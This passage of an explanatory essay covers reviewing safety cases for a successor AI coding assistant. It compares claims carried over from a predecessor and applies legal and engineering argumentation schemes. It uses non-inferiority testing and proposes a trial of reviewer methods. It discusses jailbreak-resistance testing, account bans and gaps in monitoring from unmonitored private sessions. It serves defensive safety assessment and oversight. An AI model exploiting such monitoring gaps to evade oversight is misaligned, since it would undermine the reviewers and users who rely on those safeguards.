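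The company also switches memory off for the launch, so that dispute doesn't matter for now. Under the reason model, Priya and Tom would then have to accept an assistant with private sessions that nobody monitors. They follow the result model instead, because nobody has tested whether Coder 1 would have been acceptable without the safeguards that its reviewers left out of their reasons.

### The recorded verdict

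The reviewers can carry over the whole acceptance, carry it over for only some claims, or ask for a full assessment. The two remaining differences rule out the first option, but they don't affect everything in Coder 1's safety case. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid say engineers should assess how each change affects the original safety argument. Priya and Tom therefore go through the argument claim by claim. The claims below are simplified from Clymer and colleagues' example.

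| Claim in Coder 1's safety case | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | carry over | the risk is the same, and recent incidents show no new kind of request |
| The estimate of risk without the assistant is sound | carry over | it doesn't depend on which assistant the company sells |
| The testers are at least as capable as beginner attackers | carry over | the company used the same team |
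| The assistant resists jailbreaks | accept on new evidence | the company retrained the model and repeated the test |
| Bans slow attackers down enough | assess fully | the card check is weaker, and private sessions avoid bans |
| The company will find and fix new weaknesses within a month | assess fully | it can't see attacks in private sessions |
| The total risk is below the limit | assess fully | it depends on the two claims above |

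The reviewers record the verdict as "carried over for some claims" and don't approve the launch yet. To settle the last claim, the company needs what Clymer and colleagues call an *uplift model*. It estimates how much harm beginners would cause without the assistant, how much they would cause with it, and how far the safeguards reduce the difference. One input is how long beginners are willing to keep trying. If almost all of them would give up after 20 hours, even 50 hours might be enough, so the failed comparison doesn't show that Coder 2 is too dangerous.

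In the record, the reviewers list the exact versions, require internet access and memory to stay off, and describe the disagreement about memory so the next reviewers don't have to rediscover it. They also explain how the company could get a quicker answer. If it restores the identity check and monitors every session, $D$ will be empty. The reviewers could then carry over the whole acceptance, provided its other premises hold, including that the added safeguards don't interfere with the old ones.

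### The comparison as an argumentation scheme

To use this comparison in a safety case, the company must present it as an argument others can check. An argumentation scheme gives the argument a standard form and a set of *critical questions* about where arguments of that type tend to fail. *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) gives formal schemes for arguing from precedent. ASPIC+ is a framework for arguments whose conclusions hold only until someone raises a good objection.

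Adapted to Coder 2, their main scheme runs as follows:

1. Coder 1 and Coder 2 share some safeguards (limited hacking ability, strong refusals and account bans) and one risk (they run programs).
2. Reviewers accepted Coder 1, so the shared safeguards outweigh the shared risk.
3. Therefore, Coder 2 is acceptable.

The second step is weak because reviewers accepted Coder 1 with all its safeguards, including those that Coder 2 lacks. Prakken and colleagues handle this with *undercutters*, which are objections to the step from premises to conclusion. A missing safeguard undercuts the second step, and an added risk undercuts the third. The company can defeat an undercutter only with another undercutter, by showing that something substitutes for the difference or cancels it.

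Prakken and colleagues stress that an undercutter succeeds regardless of anyone's preferences, so a reviewer can't dismiss the missing identity check by saying that the shared safeguards matter more. The parties use judgement later, when they argue about whether a substitute is strong enough. In the example, the difference between 2 and 10 hours settled that question. Additional strengths, such as Coder 2's higher refusal rate, have their own schemes. These can't repair an argument that an undercutter has defeated, and serve mostly to reassure a judge that an argument that has already succeeded isn't a close call.

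The legal example in the paper shows how much one unanswered difference can matter. It treats *Mason*, the dispute over the drink recipe, as undecided and argues for the plaintiff from *M. Bryce and Associates v. Gladstone*. In *Bryce*, a software company showed its method for designing information systems to possible customers, who then copied it. Both plaintiffs disclosed their secrets in negotiations, but both had taken security measures and dealt with people who knew that the information was confidential. There are three differences that hurt Mason:

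| Difference | The plaintiff's answer |
|---|---|
| Others could reverse-engineer Mason's recipe | his product was unique, which cancels this |
| Mason had no nondisclosure agreement | his security measures substitute for it |
| Mason's case doesn't list identical products | none |

The argument fails because of the last difference, but the real Mason won his case and was awarded one dollar in damages. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the products may have been identical, and that the analysts left this out because it was too obvious to mention. Here too, "absent" may only mean that a fact was not recorded.

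The second answer in the table would be dangerous in safety review. Mason is offering security measures as a substitute for a nondisclosure agreement, but the plaintiff in *Bryce* had both. The formal definition allows this because it requires only that the two factors favour the same side and share an ancestor in the hierarchy. It would also allow Coder 2's account bans to substitute for full monitoring. If a system had two layers of protection and its successor has one, the remaining layer hasn't replaced the other. A reviewer should accept a substitute only if it is new or improved, or if tests show that the lost safeguard wasn't needed.

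The definition is also broader than the one in Wyner and colleagues' earlier version, which requires the two factors to share a parent. The bans would count even under the narrower rule, since they share a parent with monitoring.

Some useful critical questions come from safety engineering rather than law. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, propose ten schemes for safety arguments, including one that infers that an event is unlikely because it has rarely happened. They illustrate it with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had classed a fuel leak as "Improbable" on the basis of past service data, but engineers had since modified the Nimrod so that it could refuel in flight. Anyone who relies on an earlier acceptance should also ask Yuan and Kelly's "modification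 question", which is whether any change has made past experience a poor guide to the future.

Combining the legal and engineering questions gives a checklist for the whole comparison:

| Critical question | Answer for Coder 2 |
|---|---|
| Did reviewers fully assess the earlier system for this risk? | yes |
| Does the new system add a risk? | internet access and, according to Tom, memory |
| Does it lack a safeguard? | full monitoring and the identity check |
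| Is each proposed substitute strong enough? | the card check isn't |
| Have reviewers refused a system with the same shared features? | none on file |
| Does the description match the system? | not at first, because the company tested Coder 2 without internet access |
| Have changes made past experience a poor guide? | yes, because the company retrained the model |

### Comparative arguments in safety-case templates

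Lee and colleagues' 2026 framework for AI safety cases distinguishes a *comparative* argument, that a system performs no worse than a baseline on relevant measures, from a *comparison-based* argument, that a system is safe because it resembles a safe one. The company's original request was comparison-based. Priya and Tom moved it closer to a comparative argument by naming the respects in which Coder 2 had to be no worse.

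Comparative arguments seem to be fairly uncommon. In their summary of the 112 studies they reviewed, Lee and colleagues link nine explicitly to this type and five more by inference. Besides the problem of unassessed baselines, they found that such claims often omit how much worse the new system could be. Their templates therefore require developers to name the comparator and the thresholds, and to list the changes that would trigger a new review. Coder 2's record already contains much of this information and could support individual claims in the new safety case, while other evidence supports the rest.

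The framework also has a pattern for systems that change after release. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update, supported partly by tests that find "no statistically significant degradation". A smaller test makes this easier to satisfy, as with a loose margin of error in the EU test. Suppose an assistant refuses 96 out of 100 harmful requests before an update and 91 out of a different 100 afterwards. Its failures have more than doubled, from 4 to 9, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

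Lee and colleagues use a better standard elsewhere, called *non-inferiority*. The developer first sets the largest acceptable deterioration, then has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any deterioration is smaller. If the limit were two percentage points, the update above would fail, and a smaller test would make passing harder.

The paper's own case study misapplies the non-inferiority test. It compares pairs of human reviewers with mixed pairs of one human and one AI model in evaluating government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0 per cent for the human pairs and 2.8 per cent for the mixed pairs. The paper compares the mixed pairs' total inconsistency with a limit of 5 per cent, but a non-inferiority test should use the difference between the two kinds of pair, which was −0.2 percentage points, together with its uncertainty. The measure also covers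 only agreement, so two reviewers who made the same mistake would count as consistent.

### Has anyone tested this with safety reviewers?

There appears to be no published trial in which safety reviewers used factors and precedents to decide whether an acceptance should carry over, although a wider search might find one. Lee and colleagues' case study shows how to build a comparative argument but doesn't test whether reviewers make better decisions when they use one.

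The closest work seems to be *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, which presents a program for conducting reviews as structured dialogues. The engineer proposes and defends the safety argument, the reviewer questions and challenges it, and each follows different rules. The program records what each has said and accepted. The researchers report that user evaluations suggest the approach is useful. These evaluations give some support to reviewing arguments through set moves and questions, but the dialogues weren't comparisons with an accepted system.

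*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours safety cases but acknowledges critics' point that they, too, lack robust evidence of effectiveness as a regulatory approach. It says that, in practice, organisations adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible.

A trial of the precedent method would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of files like those for Coder 1 and Coder 2 and plant differences between them, some harmless and some that raise the risk. Half the reviewers would use the table of differences and the critical questions, and the other half would work in their usual way. The researchers could count how many dangerous differences each group missed and how many harmless ones led to unnecessary assessments. The list of features given to reviewers should omit some of the dangerous differences. Otherwise, the trial would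 test only how well people fill in a table, and not whether using the table makes them less likely to notice differences it leaves out.
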